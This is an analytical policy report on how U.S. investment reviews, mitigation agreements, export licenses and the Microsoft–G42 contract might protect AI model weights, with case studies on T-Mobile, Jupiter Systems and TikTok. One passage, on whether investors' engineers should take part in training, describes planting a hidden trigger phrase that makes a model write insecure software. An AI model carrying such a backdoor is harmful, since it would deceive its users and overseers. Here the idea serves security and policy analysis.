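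Pillsbury attributes the lower mitigation figures in 2025 partly to the lapses in government funding. This is plausible, because understaffed agencies will probably take longer to negotiate. Parties refiled 14 of the 2025 notices in 2026, and any agreements from those cases will count toward the 2026 figures.

Any effect of the policy may show up in the deals that CFIUS stopped. When Trump issued the memorandum, Latham & Watkins warned that it could lead to more prohibition and less mitigation. Clifford Chance counts nine notices in 2025 that ended in a presidential order or were abandoned over CFIUS's concerns, up from six in 2024. This is weak evidence because the increase is small and the mix of deals also changed. Notices involving makers of semiconductors and electronic components rose from four to 17, according to Pillsbury.

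The law firm Covington described CFIUS as evolving its use of mitigation in early 2026, not generally retreating from it. Officials were more willing to end outdated agreements but were looking more closely at government supplies, ownership in the defense industry and competition with China. CFIUS ended 23 agreements and sets of conditions in 2025, which left 234 in force, eight fewer than a year before.

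There is a good argument for ending some mitigation agreements. The number of active agreements grew from about five in 2000 to almost 230 in 2022. The law requires the agencies to review them periodically and end or amend those that a threat no longer justifies. *After the mitigation boom*, by the law firm Freshfields, argues for pruning "zombie" agreements, which it says cost investors money and stretch the government's monitoring capacity long after their original purpose has faded.

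But Trump's preference for tasks with a deadline doesn't suit the protection of model weights very well. A company can replace a supplier's software or sell a business unit and be finished. Our fund's observer is as much of a risk in the fifth year as in the first, and perhaps a greater one if the developer's models have become more capable. The fund is not from an adversary country, so Trump's promise to stop using open-ended agreements does not cover it, although his general preference does. If CFIUS wanted terms the parties could complete by a set date, it would probably ask the fund to give up the observer.

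### The golden share in U.S. Steel

Trump approved a deal that contained a perpetual obligation four months after he criticized such obligations. President Biden had blocked the Japanese company Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel in January 2025. *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement* (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025) reports that Trump lifted the prohibition on June 13 on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement. Under the agreement, U.S. Steel gave the government a "golden share", a single share with special powers over the company.

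The law firm Cravath pieced together the terms of the government's share in U.S. Steel from press reports and a social media post by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The government can't sell the share and earns nothing from it. The President, or someone he designates, must consent before U.S. Steel takes certain steps. According to S&P Global, these include changing its name, moving its headquarters, closing or idling American plants, moving production or jobs abroad, buying competing American businesses, and reducing the investment it promised.

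The President can also appoint a director. In a November 2025 letter to U.S. Steel, Trump (2025) named David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, to the board and designated Commerce under secretary William Kimmitt to exercise the other powers. He wrote that American national security depends on the continued operation of the company and its plants.

A golden share lets the government act earlier than the usual terms do. Under those terms, an auditor may discover in March that a company broke a promise the previous June. With a golden share, the director the President appoints can hear about a decision while the board is still discussing it, and the President can veto it before the company carries it out. Nippon Steel's alternative was Biden's prohibition. It and U.S. Steel said the arrangement would protect national security while leaving Nippon Steel enough freedom to run the business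 profitably.

David Plotinsky, who once led the Justice Department's reviews of foreign investment, told S&P Global that it is "not normal for the government to get shares in companies it reviews". Some of the powers are also hard to link to a risk from the purchase. A foreign owner might close plants that the military needs, but changing the company's name poses no obvious danger. Nippon Steel wanted the powers to expire after three or four years, according to The Daily Upside, but the government refused.

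The share also involves the President in the company's commercial decisions. Noah (2026), in *How Steelworkers Might Shape the Midterm Elections*, argues that this puts Trump in a difficult position. A President who can veto plant closures is likely to share the blame for any closure he allows.

Dechert thinks golden shares may become relevant to other prominent deals, including those that involve critical supply chains or are politically sensitive. A foreign takeover of a leading AI developer would fit both descriptions. With a golden share, the President could forbid the developer to move its model weights abroad, and a government director could ask to see evaluation results before a model's release. A President could also use that veto to bargain over unrelated matters, such as how a chatbot answers questions about him. A golden share would be a far too drastic remedy for a 2 percent stake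 with a board observer.

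## Whether the government can verify and enforce an agreement

A golden share puts someone the President chose inside the company. Under an ordinary mitigation agreement, the agencies have to check from outside whether the company and its investor are complying. The terms drafted for our fund, with its 2 percent stake and board observer, do not help if the agencies don't detect a breach.

### Who does the checking

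For each agreement, the Treasury designates at least one CFIUS member as the monitoring agency. Since 2019, it has always designated itself and at least one other member. According to CFIUS, monitoring usually begins with a meeting where officials and the company agree on what unclear terms mean. The company then trains its staff, sends regular reports and tells the agencies about any suspected violation. Officials can ask questions at any time, inspect the premises and review compliance in person or remotely.

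On a site visit, officials interview executives and ordinary employees, review records and systems, and check physical and electronic access controls. At our developer, they could ask an engineer to try opening the weights from an account that is not on the access list. This test would expose a badly configured server, but it would not show whether someone on the list had made an extra copy a month earlier, unless the logs recorded it.

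Most of the evidence comes from the company or from auditors it pays. CFIUS therefore asks auditors, monitors and security officers to avoid conflicts of interest or disclose them. It can also seek information from third parties, and in a rule published in the Federal Register (2024), the Treasury said it could imagine asking banks, underwriters and service providers. For an AI developer, the most useful source would be the cloud company that hosts the model weights, because it may have access logs that the developer cannot edit.

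One commenter on the rule pointed out that the officials who enforce an agreement may not be the ones who negotiated it, and asked for a record of how to interpret each agreement. The Treasury would need such a record for an AI agreement. For example, the developer might train a smaller model on the outputs of a protected one. The negotiators may have meant "weights" to cover the smaller model, but five years later there may be nobody at the agency who remembers.

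### Forty visits for 234 agreements

At the end of 2025, CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions. Its agencies made 40 site visits that year, compared with 79 in 2024. If each visit covered a different agreement or set of conditions, the agencies would need about six years to cover all 234 at the 2025 pace, and about three years at the 2024 pace.

The drop from 2024 to 2025 looks less severe when 2023 is included. *As CFIUS Announces Significant Penalties, Companies and Investors Confront a Shift* (2024), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, reports 43 visits and 246 agreements for 2023, almost the same ratio as in 2025. The high number in 2024 may have been the exception. The lapses in government funding probably also reduced visits in 2025, and Covington reports that some agencies have fewer staff.

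CFIUS doesn't publish how it divides its visits among companies, so the average doesn't show how often officials visit the riskiest ones. It would be sensible to make yearly visits to a company that guards military software and almost none to one that only has to keep a notice on its website. The total may also leave out remote reviews.

Even yearly visits would be too rare to stop a theft of model weights. A model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes, which can be copied over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about four and a half hours. The agencies therefore have to rely on continuous alarms and logs, and on a security officer who reports what they reveal. During a visit, the agencies can check whether the alarms are switched on and whether the officer has enough authority to do the job.

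### What a breach can cost

Since December 26, 2024, the maximum penalty for breaking an agreement has been $5 million, the value of the deal or the value of the violator's interest in the American business, whichever is greatest. The last of these measures was new, and it matters for startups because their value can multiply after a deal. If our fund paid $200,000 for 2 percent of a startup that later became worth $10 billion, its maximum penalty for a breach would be $200 million.

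CFIUS can also withdraw a deal's safe harbor and review the deal again, which can end in new conditions or a forced sale. It can negotiate a plan to repair the damage and penalize the company if it breaks that plan. It can require a party to file its future covered deals for up to five years, or seek a court order.

These powers went almost unused for decades. U.S. Treasury's *CFIUS Enforcement* says that CFIUS had issued two civil penalties by the end of 2022. Its published list now has nine, the latest from 2024. One was for false statements and forged documents in a filing, and the other eight concerned agreements, letters of assurance or interim orders.

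| Year | Penalty | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $60 million | T-Mobile failed to prevent unauthorized access to sensitive data and reported some incidents late |
| 2024 | $18 million | The parties did not move sensitive assets into a protected subsidiary |
| 2024 | $8.5 million | Majority shareholders had all the independent directors removed, including the security director |
| 2023 | $990,000 | A company twice failed to keep a notice of its foreign ownership on its website |
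| 2023 | $200,000 | A foreign buyer's stake was not sold by the deadline |
| 2023 | $100,000 | The same failure in another deal |
| 2019 | $750,000 | A party did not restrict and monitor access to protected data |
| 2018 | $1 million | A party repeatedly broke its agreement, for instance by not setting up security policies |

The penalties don't obviously match the danger of each violation. The penalty for the missing website notice was more than three times the combined penalties for the two late sales, although a late sale leaves a risky investor in place. For the late sales, CFIUS took into account that the pandemic had made selling difficult and that one of the parties was small. In the website case, managers were involved and the company had not reported itself.

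Many violations lead to no penalty. The monitoring agencies can instead send a letter that records the violation, which may count against the company if it commits another. They generally do this for first-time, accidental breaches with little potential for harm. CFIUS's four examples include a failure to prevent unauthorized access to restricted intellectual property. At our developer, a letter might be the right response if an employee opened the wrong folder by accident and nothing left the company, but the agencies would need reliable logs to distinguish that from theft.

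### T-Mobile

T-Mobile, whose largest shareholder is Deutsche Telekom of Germany, signed its national security agreement in 2018 in connection with its merger with Sprint and the foreign ownership of the combined company. CFIUS found that between August 2020 and June 2021 the company failed to take appropriate measures against unauthorized access to certain sensitive data. It also failed to report some incidents promptly, which delayed the committee's efforts to investigate and limit any harm.

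T-Mobile said that technical problems had affected a few information requests from law enforcement agencies, that it had reported the issue and that there was no data breach, according to BNN Bloomberg's *US Watchdog Cfius Discloses $60 Million Fine Against T-Mobile* (2024). CFIUS concluded that T-Mobile's violations had harmed national security, but it has not published enough for outsiders to judge which account is right.

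The penalty against T-Mobile is the largest CFIUS has imposed, but it was small compared with the company's roughly $26 billion merger. The public learned of it only in August 2024, more than three years after the last violation. The new maximum would have made no difference, because the old rules also allowed penalties up to the value of the deal. Publicity may have hurt T-Mobile more than the penalty did. CFIUS could name the company because T-Mobile had already disclosed the agreement.

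For an AI developer, the late reports are the more worrying part of the case. The agencies can still warn the people affected if they learn of a leak of customer records a month late, but by then a thief could have copied leaked model weights and run the model.

### Jupiter Systems

Suirui, the Chinese company that President Trump ordered to sell Jupiter Systems in July 2025, never signed a mitigation agreement. In December 2024, CFIUS proposed one that would have made Suirui a passive owner, restricted its access to Jupiter's products, data and systems, and required independent cybersecurity audits. The Wire China, a magazine that covers Chinese business, reports that Suirui and Jupiter rejected the terms and soon stopped dealing with the committee.

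The order gave Suirui 120 days to sell. CFIUS extended the deadline twice, until February 3, 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's complaint (2026). The department sued six days after that deadline. The Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice’s First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026) cites the department's statement that it had never before asked a court to enforce a presidential order under the CFIUS statute.

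Suirui said it was willing to sell on reasonable terms. It argued that CFIUS had violated its right to due process by summarizing the unclassified evidence instead of disclosing it, and that years of ownership without proven harm showed there was no emergency. On May 26, Judge Amir Ali rejected these arguments and put Jupiter under a receiver, an outsider who runs the company for the court. The judge did allow companies to raise constitutional defenses in such cases, which the government had opposed.

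The judge also found monitoring and reporting inadequate because they would leave Suirui in control, according to Freshfields' *Jupiter Out of Orbit* (2026). It was enough that an owner with Suirui's ties to the Chinese state could misuse Jupiter's technology, and the government did not have to prove that Suirui had done so.

Enforcing the order has been slow and may destroy the company it was meant to protect. More than two years passed between CFIUS's first contact with Jupiter and the receiver's appointment. According to court filings, Suirui had turned down an American company's offer of just under $10.5 million, though that company's chief executive remembers only exploratory talks. A Jupiter manager testified that Suirui did not expect Beijing to approve a sale to an American buyer. Suirui appealed against the receivership, but the district court refused to suspend it during the appeal.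 By August, according to The Wire China's *Jupiter Systems Part II* (2026), Jupiter was close to bankruptcy, had recently had less than $1 million in the bank, and had found no one except Suirui to rescue it.

Nobody has publicly established what Suirui learned while it owned Jupiter. A former head of sales told The Wire China that Suirui gained access to the whole system, including code, after it replaced the chief executive in 2024. The manager who testified about the sale said Suirui had not sought Jupiter's software or technical data. When asked in court whether there had been a breach through Jupiter's products, a CFIUS official said she could not answer without revealing classified information.

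Trump's order also requires Suirui to destroy or hand over all of Jupiter's intellectual property and nonpublic source code that it holds, according to *President Trump Issues CFIUS Divestment Order of Chinese-owned Jupiter Systems* (2025), a law firm's alert. An inspector can confirm that a particular disk is empty but cannot prove that no other copy exists. An order to destroy copied model weights would be hard to verify for the same reason.

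### TikTok's draft agreement

The best-documented attempt to control a machine-learning system through a mitigation agreement concerned the video app TikTok, whose recommendation algorithm uses trained models to choose what each user sees next. TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, bought Musical.ly, an app popular with American teenagers, in 2017 without filing with CFIUS. The committee opened a case in 2019, and Trump ordered a sale in August 2020. ByteDance challenged the order in court, but both sides paused the lawsuit to negotiate.

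ByteDance submitted its last full draft in August 2022. The draft later became public through another lawsuit. Its main parts were these:

- A separate US entity, TikTok U.S. Data Security, would hold Americans' protected data and manage the sensitive parts of the service. The government would have to approve its directors.
- Oracle, the American software company, would host the data and the American platform, review the source code, and build the app from the code it had reviewed.
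- Other outside monitors and auditors would check compliance.
- The government could shut the American service down temporarily after certain breaches.

TikTok said it had spent more than $2 billion putting much of this into practice before anyone signed. The government never signed.

Officials objected in 2024 court filings that, under the proposed agreement, ByteDance would still have written the recommendation code, partly in China, and some data about American users would still have gone there. They also said that American executives would have stayed in close contact with ByteDance's leadership. The source code ran to about two billion lines, and the Justice Department said Oracle had estimated that it would need three years to review them. ByteDance's engineers changed the code constantly, so much of it would have been out of date before Oracle finished.

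The officials also did not trust ByteDance to comply. In December 2022, the company admitted that employees had obtained journalists' user data while trying to identify who was leaking information to them. The power to shut down the service did little to reassure the government, which could use it only if it discovered a breach.

In April 2024, Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok unless ByteDance sold it. TikTok sued, arguing among other things that the draft national security agreement would have protected the country while restricting speech less. On December 6, 2024, the D.C. Circuit upheld the law in *TikTok v. Garland*. The judges accepted the government's assessment that it could neither trust ByteDance nor monitor the company well enough to detect violations. They gave weight to the years officials had spent negotiating before abandoning an agreement.

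TikTok replied that the draft contained several layers of outside checks so that nobody would have to rely on ByteDance's assurances. It also complained that officials had stopped engaging seriously after August 2022 without explaining what was wrong with the draft. The first argument has some merit, because Oracle would have controlled the servers and the finished app, which is much more than an auditor who visits once a year can do. But Oracle could catch a hidden function only if its staff understood the code well enough to recognize one.

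The court deferred to the executive branch on national security and did not test whether Oracle's review would have worked, so the ruling is weaker evidence about monitoring than it may appear. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025 because of the danger to Americans' data, and did not rely on the fear that China could manipulate what Americans saw.

### The joint venture and the algorithm

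Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement of the law while he sought a buyer. In January 2026, TikTok's American business moved into a joint venture. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX each took 15 percent. ByteDance kept just under 20 percent of the venture, as well as the American advertising and online shopping businesses.

The joint venture is to retrain the recommendation algorithm on American users' data, then test and update it. Oracle keeps the algorithm in its American cloud and helps review the source code continuously. ByteDance reportedly still owns the underlying technology and licenses it to the venture.

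This arrangement is easier to supervise than the 2022 one because the people who run the algorithm no longer work for ByteDance. But retraining a model changes its weights without removing anything hidden in the surrounding code, so Oracle still has to review that code. The amount of work depends on how much new code ByteDance keeps supplying, and the companies have disclosed little about the license. The 2024 law also forbids the American service from cooperating with ByteDance to operate a recommendation algorithm. Trump certified that the arrangement satisfies the law, but some members of Congress have questioned whether the law allows a license.

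Oracle is now both an owner of the venture and its security inspector. It would lose money if its own inspectors found something serious enough to shut the service down. CFIUS tries to prevent this kind of conflict in its agreements.

### How far this applies to model weights

The government rejected TikTok's draft agreement partly because nobody could read the code fast enough. An inspector can check whether a developer is keeping its model weights secret without understanding the weights. They are stored in files, and the inspector has to know where every copy is, who can read it, and how much data leaves the servers. This is much easier than determining whether two billion lines of code contain a hidden instruction, but it is still demanding at a developer that makes new versions every week and runs them in dozens of data centers.

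A failed agreement is harder to remedy with an AI developer than with a service like TikTok. If TikTok's owner had secretly changed the algorithm to favor Chinese propaganda, the government could have stopped the manipulation by shutting the service down. Shutting down an AI developer's servers after someone has copied its weights would cut off legitimate users but not whoever has the copy. Enforcement can also be slow. The T-Mobile penalty came years after the conduct that led to it, and the Jupiter lawsuit came years after the purchase. Enforcement that late can discourage other investors from stealing weights, but it does not recover those already stolen.

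The problem of unreadable code also arises if the investor's engineers help build the model. They could train it to behave differently when it receives a secret phrase; for example, they could make it write insecure software. Such behavior would be even harder for an inspector to find in a trillion numerical weights than in ordinary source code. A term that keeps the investor's staff out of training is therefore easier to enforce than one that lets them take part subject to a later review.

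The argument about trust depends on who controls the company. ByteDance wrote the code, employed the engineers and would have had to report its own breaches. Suirui chose Jupiter's chief executive. In the $8.5 million case, the majority shareholders could remove the director responsible for overseeing compliance. Our fund has 2 percent and an observer, so it can do none of these things. The developer holds the weights and has strong commercial reasons to keep them from everyone, including its shareholders. An agreement with our fund could work even if the government distrusted the fund completely, as long as it could trust the developer.

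That trust is weakest when the developer needs the fund's money. Suppose that, a week before the fund decides whether to invest another $5 billion, the security officer finds that the observer has received a document about training methods. The officer must report it within two days, but executives may press the officer to define a breach narrowly. The agencies would be unlikely to hear about it from anyone else.

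Removing a minority investor is also much simpler than removing an owner. Jupiter had one owner and few possible buyers, and the Chinese government might have blocked a sale. A fund with 2 percent of a listed company could sell its shares on the stock exchange within weeks, and the developer would continue its work as before. The sale would end the fund's access to board meetings, but its observer would still know what was said in them.

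## The Microsoft–G42 assurance agreement

The cases so far involved foreign investment in American companies. In April 2024, Microsoft announced an investment in a foreign one. It would pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company that also sought shares in Cerebras, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. G42's chairman and controlling shareholder was Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, according to Fortune (2023).

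CFIUS had no jurisdiction over Microsoft's investment in G42, because the buyer was American and the business was foreign. It had none over the cloud contracts either, because they were sales of services. Yet the partnership could expose American model weights more than our fund's 2 percent stake would, because Microsoft might run American models in data centers that G42's group had built.

### Limits on American investment abroad

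The United States has a separate program for Americans who invest in foreign companies, but it targets China. President Biden ordered it in August 2023, and the Treasury Department published the rules in November 2024, seven months after Microsoft announced its deal. The Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), an October proposal, summarizes how the program has worked since it took effect on January 2, 2025. Americans must notify the Treasury of certain investments in Chinese semiconductor and AI businesses, and they may not make others that the government considers more dangerous, including some in quantum technology. The Treasury received about 100 notifications in the first 21 months.

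Congress wrote the program into law in December 2025 and added more countries. Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025) lists them as Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, and, while the Maduro regime lasts, Venezuela. The October 2026 proposal would implement the new law through the same two tools, notification and prohibition. The Treasury is taking comments until December 7. According to Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules*, the Treasury must issue the final rules by March 13, 2027, and the existing rules apply until then.

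The UAE is on neither the old list nor the new one. Microsoft could make the same investment today without notifying the Treasury, unless G42's ties to China were so close that it counted as a Chinese business. That is unlikely because G42 is Emirati-owned.

Export controls gave the government its influence over the deal. In 2024, companies needed a Commerce Department license to send advanced AI chips to the UAE, which Commerce had placed in a group of countries that raised concerns about missile technology. Without the chips, Microsoft could not offer much AI computing there. Microsoft and G42 therefore had a strong reason to make security commitments acceptable to Commerce, even though no law required them to sign an agreement with each other.

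### What the two companies agreed

The Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement is, despite its name, a contract between two companies, Microsoft and G42. They developed it in close consultation with the US and UAE governments, according to Microsoft's announcement. It requires each company to give security assurances to its home government, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad*, a Reuters report from May 2024 based partly on an interview with Smith. At that time the United States and the UAE had no direct agreement on transfers of sensitive technology. They concluded separate AI cooperation agreements in September 2024 and May 2025.

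Neither company has published the text. Their statements and some press reports give a partial picture of its terms:

- Both companies must meet or exceed US standards for cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection, responsible AI and customer checks, as Microsoft put it in November 2025.
- G42 must find out who is using Microsoft's technology and must not let Chinese firms train AI models with it, Microsoft executives told Reuters.
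- Microsoft can impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London.
- G42 may not use Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance, and needs Microsoft's permission to share the technology with other governments or militaries. This comes from the news site Semafor, which also reported that US Defense Department contractors audit the data centers Microsoft operates.

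A joint statement, Microsoft's *Another important step in advancing responsible AI to serve the world* (2024), added that the companies' joint compliance committee meets quarterly and that their teams review progress weekly. The companies also referred to "support and oversight" by both governments but did not explain what this involves. It could range from reading an annual summary to inspecting the servers.

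Some of the best-known commitments may not be in the agreement. G42 does no business with anyone on the US government's consolidated list of restricted parties, but the joint statement describes this as corporate policy, which G42 could presumably change. G42 may have removed Chinese equipment from its data centers as a term of the agreement, or it may have done so beforehand to win Microsoft's confidence.

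In 2024, Smith called the provisions for Commerce's approval "informal". He said people knew pretty clearly whether Gina Raimondo, then the Commerce Secretary, approved of something. An understanding that depends on one official is weaker than a written right to approve or refuse, and Raimondo left office in January 2025.

### G42's Chinese connections

Members of Congress objected to the partnership from the start. Michael McCaul, the Republican who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in May 2024 that Congress had not received a comprehensive briefing, and doubted that the safeguards would stop Chinese espionage in the UAE. In July, the House Select Committee on the CCP warned in its *Summary of Select Committee Inquiry into Microsoft/G42 Partnership* (2024) of a "backdoor" through which advanced American technology could reach China. The committee had found in January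 that G42 had extensive ties to Chinese companies involved in state surveillance and military research. It accepted that the deal could be very good for the United States, but wanted the National Intelligence Council to assess the risks before the government let the deal proceed.

Microsoft says it consulted members of both parties while drafting the agreement and changed it in response to their suggestions. Outsiders cannot tell which objections the agreement addressed without seeing its text.

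A more serious allegation emerged later. Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) relays a Financial Times report about a 2022 US intelligence assessment. According to that assessment, G42 had passed technology to Huawei that China then used to improve two types of missile. G42 called the allegation "false and defamatory". The alleged conduct predates the agreement, but if the allegation is true, G42's own assurances would be much harder to trust.

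G42 says it sold its holdings in the Chinese companies ByteDance, xFusion and Honor in November 2023, and its investment arm said in early 2024 that it had left China completely. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* reports that, according to a G42 representative, the company also scrapped Chinese hardware that had cost between $1.7 billion and $2 billion. Another representative admitted that much of this equipment had already lost a good deal of its value. Microsoft officials said their staff had watched workers strip out Huawei equipment.

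The removal of the hardware is better evidence of a change than the sale of the shares, because a Huawei switch can't leak data from G42 once it has been removed, whoever owns the shares. In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that G42's Chinese investments had moved to Lunate, a new Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoun also oversees. CSIS concluded that this looked more like a reorganization than a true divestment. The transfer may still have reduced contact between G42's engineers and the Chinese companies, but Sheikh Tahnoun, who controls G42, still oversaw the investments.

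### Sending weights to the UAE

Smith told Reuters in 2024 that the partnership could enter a second phase, in which Microsoft would export model weights as well as chips. He gave no firm date and said the companies had yet to work out how to protect the weights. The companies were also considering markets beyond the UAE, and Microsoft executives mentioned Turkey and Egypt.

Protecting the weights was technically difficult because nobody could encrypt them while a model was using them. A company can encrypt stored weights, but the chips have to read them unencrypted to answer a prompt, so an intruder with enough access to a running server might be able to copy them. Smith thought promising ways to encrypt weights in use were at least a year away.

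As an alternative, Microsoft considered a "vault within a vault", a physically separate part of the data center that would hold the AI chips and the weights and that fewer people could enter. This would keep ordinary building staff and other tenants away from the servers. It would not stop someone with a legitimate account from copying the weights over the network, so Microsoft would also need to restrict accounts and monitor how much data left the vault.

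Copies of some American companies' closed models are very likely now in the UAE. In November 2025, Microsoft said it was using its chips there "to provide access to advanced AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic" and other developers, including itself. This most naturally means that the chips run the models, which they can't do without the weights. It also fits how Microsoft and G42 executives described the new data centers to CSIS, as places to run models for customers, not to train them.

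The evidence does not prove that any particular model runs locally, because a server in Abu Dhabi can also pass a prompt to a model running in another country. Microsoft did not say which models run locally, whether it has built the vault, or whether it considers the second phase to have begun. Computer Weekly wrote that the chips were "powering" OpenAI and Anthropic models, but it seems to have been paraphrasing Microsoft's statement rather than confirming it independently.

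Commerce withdrew its control on model weights in November 2026 without ever enforcing it against such transfers. The protection of any weights in the UAE therefore depends on the developers' contracts with Microsoft, Microsoft's agreement with G42, and the conditions attached to the chips.

### Who owns and guards the buildings

CSIS reports that Khazna was building three data centers for Microsoft in the UAE, with a combined capacity of 160 megawatts, enough for nearly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. G42 owns 60 percent of Khazna. The rest belongs to e&, a state-owned telecommunications company that works with both Microsoft and Huawei on its networks.

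The draft mitigation agreement for our fund would have let US agencies object before an AI developer stored its weights in any building in which the fund's government had an interest. Such buildings are central to Microsoft's plan. Microsoft operates the servers itself, so G42 does not automatically have access to them, but companies in G42's group may know the buildings' layout and supply some of the people who work there.

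In October 2024, four American researchers from CSIS, the RAND Corporation and the Carnegie Endowment toured a 21-megawatt data center that G42 and Khazna had built for Microsoft. G42 and Microsoft representatives told them that its security matched typical American commercial standards and included more than 100 controls from a catalog published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The researchers found nothing to contradict this but said they could not fully verify it. The UAE government paid for travel and accommodation for some of the group, but not for the RAND participants, and had no say in the group's report.

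Matching the security of an American data center would not be enough to keep out Chinese intelligence, because commercial security mainly protects against criminals and privacy breaches. CSIS cites RAND research showing that protecting model weights from a determined state requires much stronger security than AI companies or cloud providers currently achieve anywhere.

Core42, a G42 subsidiary, sells software that encrypts customers' data on Azure in the UAE so that foreign governments cannot read it, even if they have a legal right to demand it. G42 presents this as protection for sensitive records such as Emirati health data. The encryption could also make it harder for American officials to check how a customer uses a model.

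War has added a physical danger. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that Iranian drones and missiles hit data centers in Bahrain and the UAE that year, and that Amazon's servers in both countries went offline in early March and were still offline in July, when the article was published. The developer would have other copies of any model weights destroyed in a strike, but the weights could become easier to steal because a damaged building would be harder to guard and its disks harder to account for.

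### Licenses and their conditions

An export license lets a company send particular items to a particular recipient, and Commerce can attach conditions to the license. G42 showed the CSIS group documents that described such conditions. The conditions covered dealings with blacklisted companies, inspections, reports to Commerce about any noncompliance, record-keeping and computer security monitoring.

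This gives the government influence that CFIUS usually lacks once it has cleared a deal. A company building data centers keeps needing new chips, so Commerce can refuse the next shipment if it is unhappy with how the company handled the last one. In Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025), Smith said Microsoft had been close to running out of computing capacity in the UAE before Commerce approved its applications that September.

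By then G42 had removed its Chinese equipment but was still waiting for its own license. It received one in November 2025 for 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. (TNW wrongly describes the assurance agreement as one with the two governments.)

| When | Who could receive chips in the UAE | How many | Known conditions |
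|---|---|---|---|
| Under Biden | Microsoft | The equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s | Cybersecurity and national security requirements |
| September 2025 | Microsoft | The equivalent of 60,400 more A100s | Updated, stricter safeguards |
| November 2025 | G42 | 35,000 newer chips | Security and reporting requirements |
| July 2026 | UAE government, G42, Core42 and eight American companies | No limit, and no license needed | General limits on end uses and users; approval of G42 and Core42 expires in April 2027 |

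The July rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), moved the UAE into the same export-control group as many American allies. Other buyers in the UAE still need a license for advanced chips. The eight American companies are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Anthropic is not among them, but its models can still run in the UAE on chips that belong to an approved cloud provider.

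Commerce justified the change by citing the UAE's export controls, its military partnership with the United States and its support in the war against Iran. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) also mentions an Emirati commitment to match investments in the UAE with investments in American AI infrastructure.

The critics writing in Just Security argue that Commerce gave up a valuable source of control and got no new security commitments in return. Commerce had used licenses to limit remote access from China, and those limits ended along with the licenses. The US government also has less information about the data centers and less authority over them, which the critics think could make model weights harder to protect from theft.

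Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that approved companies still need a license if the chips are destined for a company with a Chinese parent, or if they know the chips will train models for Chinese companies for military-intelligence purposes or weapons of mass destruction. Commerce's November 2026 rule on remote access to chips may restore more of what the July rule removed. But these rules govern who uses the chips, and they don't require a locked vault or a limit on how many people can copy the weights.

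G42 responded to the July rule by promising to maintain "rigorous safeguards". It had already announced plans in February for an "enhanced assurance framework" for American chips, according to The National (2026). This framework is separate from the 2024 agreement with Microsoft. Also in February, Jacob Helberg, a State Department official, told Congress that G42 had agreed to build a "common operating picture", a system that would let American officials see whether anyone was using its computing clusters in breach of export rules. By April, the State Department described G42 and its partners as still "exploring" the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The system would be a real improvement on quarterly meetings if G42 built it and could not edit what officials saw.

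License decisions are also open to political influence. Before Trump returned to office, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoun bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a Trump family cryptocurrency business, and Democrats in Congress have asked whether this affected the chip approvals. Helberg rejected the suggestion, saying the United States wants to export AI chips anyway. No one has established any wrongdoing, but the episode shows why it matters that the conditions and the reasons for them are mostly secret.

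### Turning G42 into an American company

Under the July rule, G42 and Core42 will lose the right to receive chips without a license on April 6, 2027 unless they "become U.S. companies" by then or successfully apply to keep it. In September 2026, according to TNW, Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Another option was a new company in the United States. G42 declined to comment.

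Such a change could give CFIUS a role it did not have in 2024. If G42 moved its business into an American company and Emirati investors kept a stake, the committee might be able to review later changes in their holdings or rights. That would depend on how the company was structured, and Commerce has not said how much American ownership it would accept.

Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026), in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, expect the rule to reduce the mandatory CFIUS filings that approved companies must make when they invest in American businesses, because one of the filing tests depends on export licenses. G42 might now be able to buy stakes in some American chip companies without a mandatory filing, although CFIUS could still review the purchase. MGX gains less because it is not on the approved list. Commerce has promised only to look favorably on its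 license applications, and the UAE government's approval does not extend to state-owned companies.

### Comparison with a mitigation agreement

The two kinds of agreement cover similar subjects, such as access, customers and reporting, but they differ in who can enforce them.

| | CFIUS mitigation agreement | Microsoft–G42 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | The US government and the company, the investor or both | Microsoft and G42 |
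| Legal force | A federal statute and the agreement itself | A binding private contract |
| Monitor | Government agencies, often with auditors the company pays | Microsoft and a joint committee, with unspecified government oversight and reported audits by defense contractors |
| Penalty for a breach | A fine of up to $5 million or more, a new review or a forced sale | Financial penalties through arbitration in London |
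| Publicity | Text secret; yearly totals and a list of fines published | Text secret; the companies choose what to disclose |

A private contract has some advantages. CFIUS may impose only terms that address a risk from the deal under review, whereas Microsoft and G42 could agree to any terms, including a ban on surveillance. Microsoft also says that it could seize G42's assets in many countries if it won in London. The US government might find it harder to collect a fine from an Emirati company with few assets in the United States.

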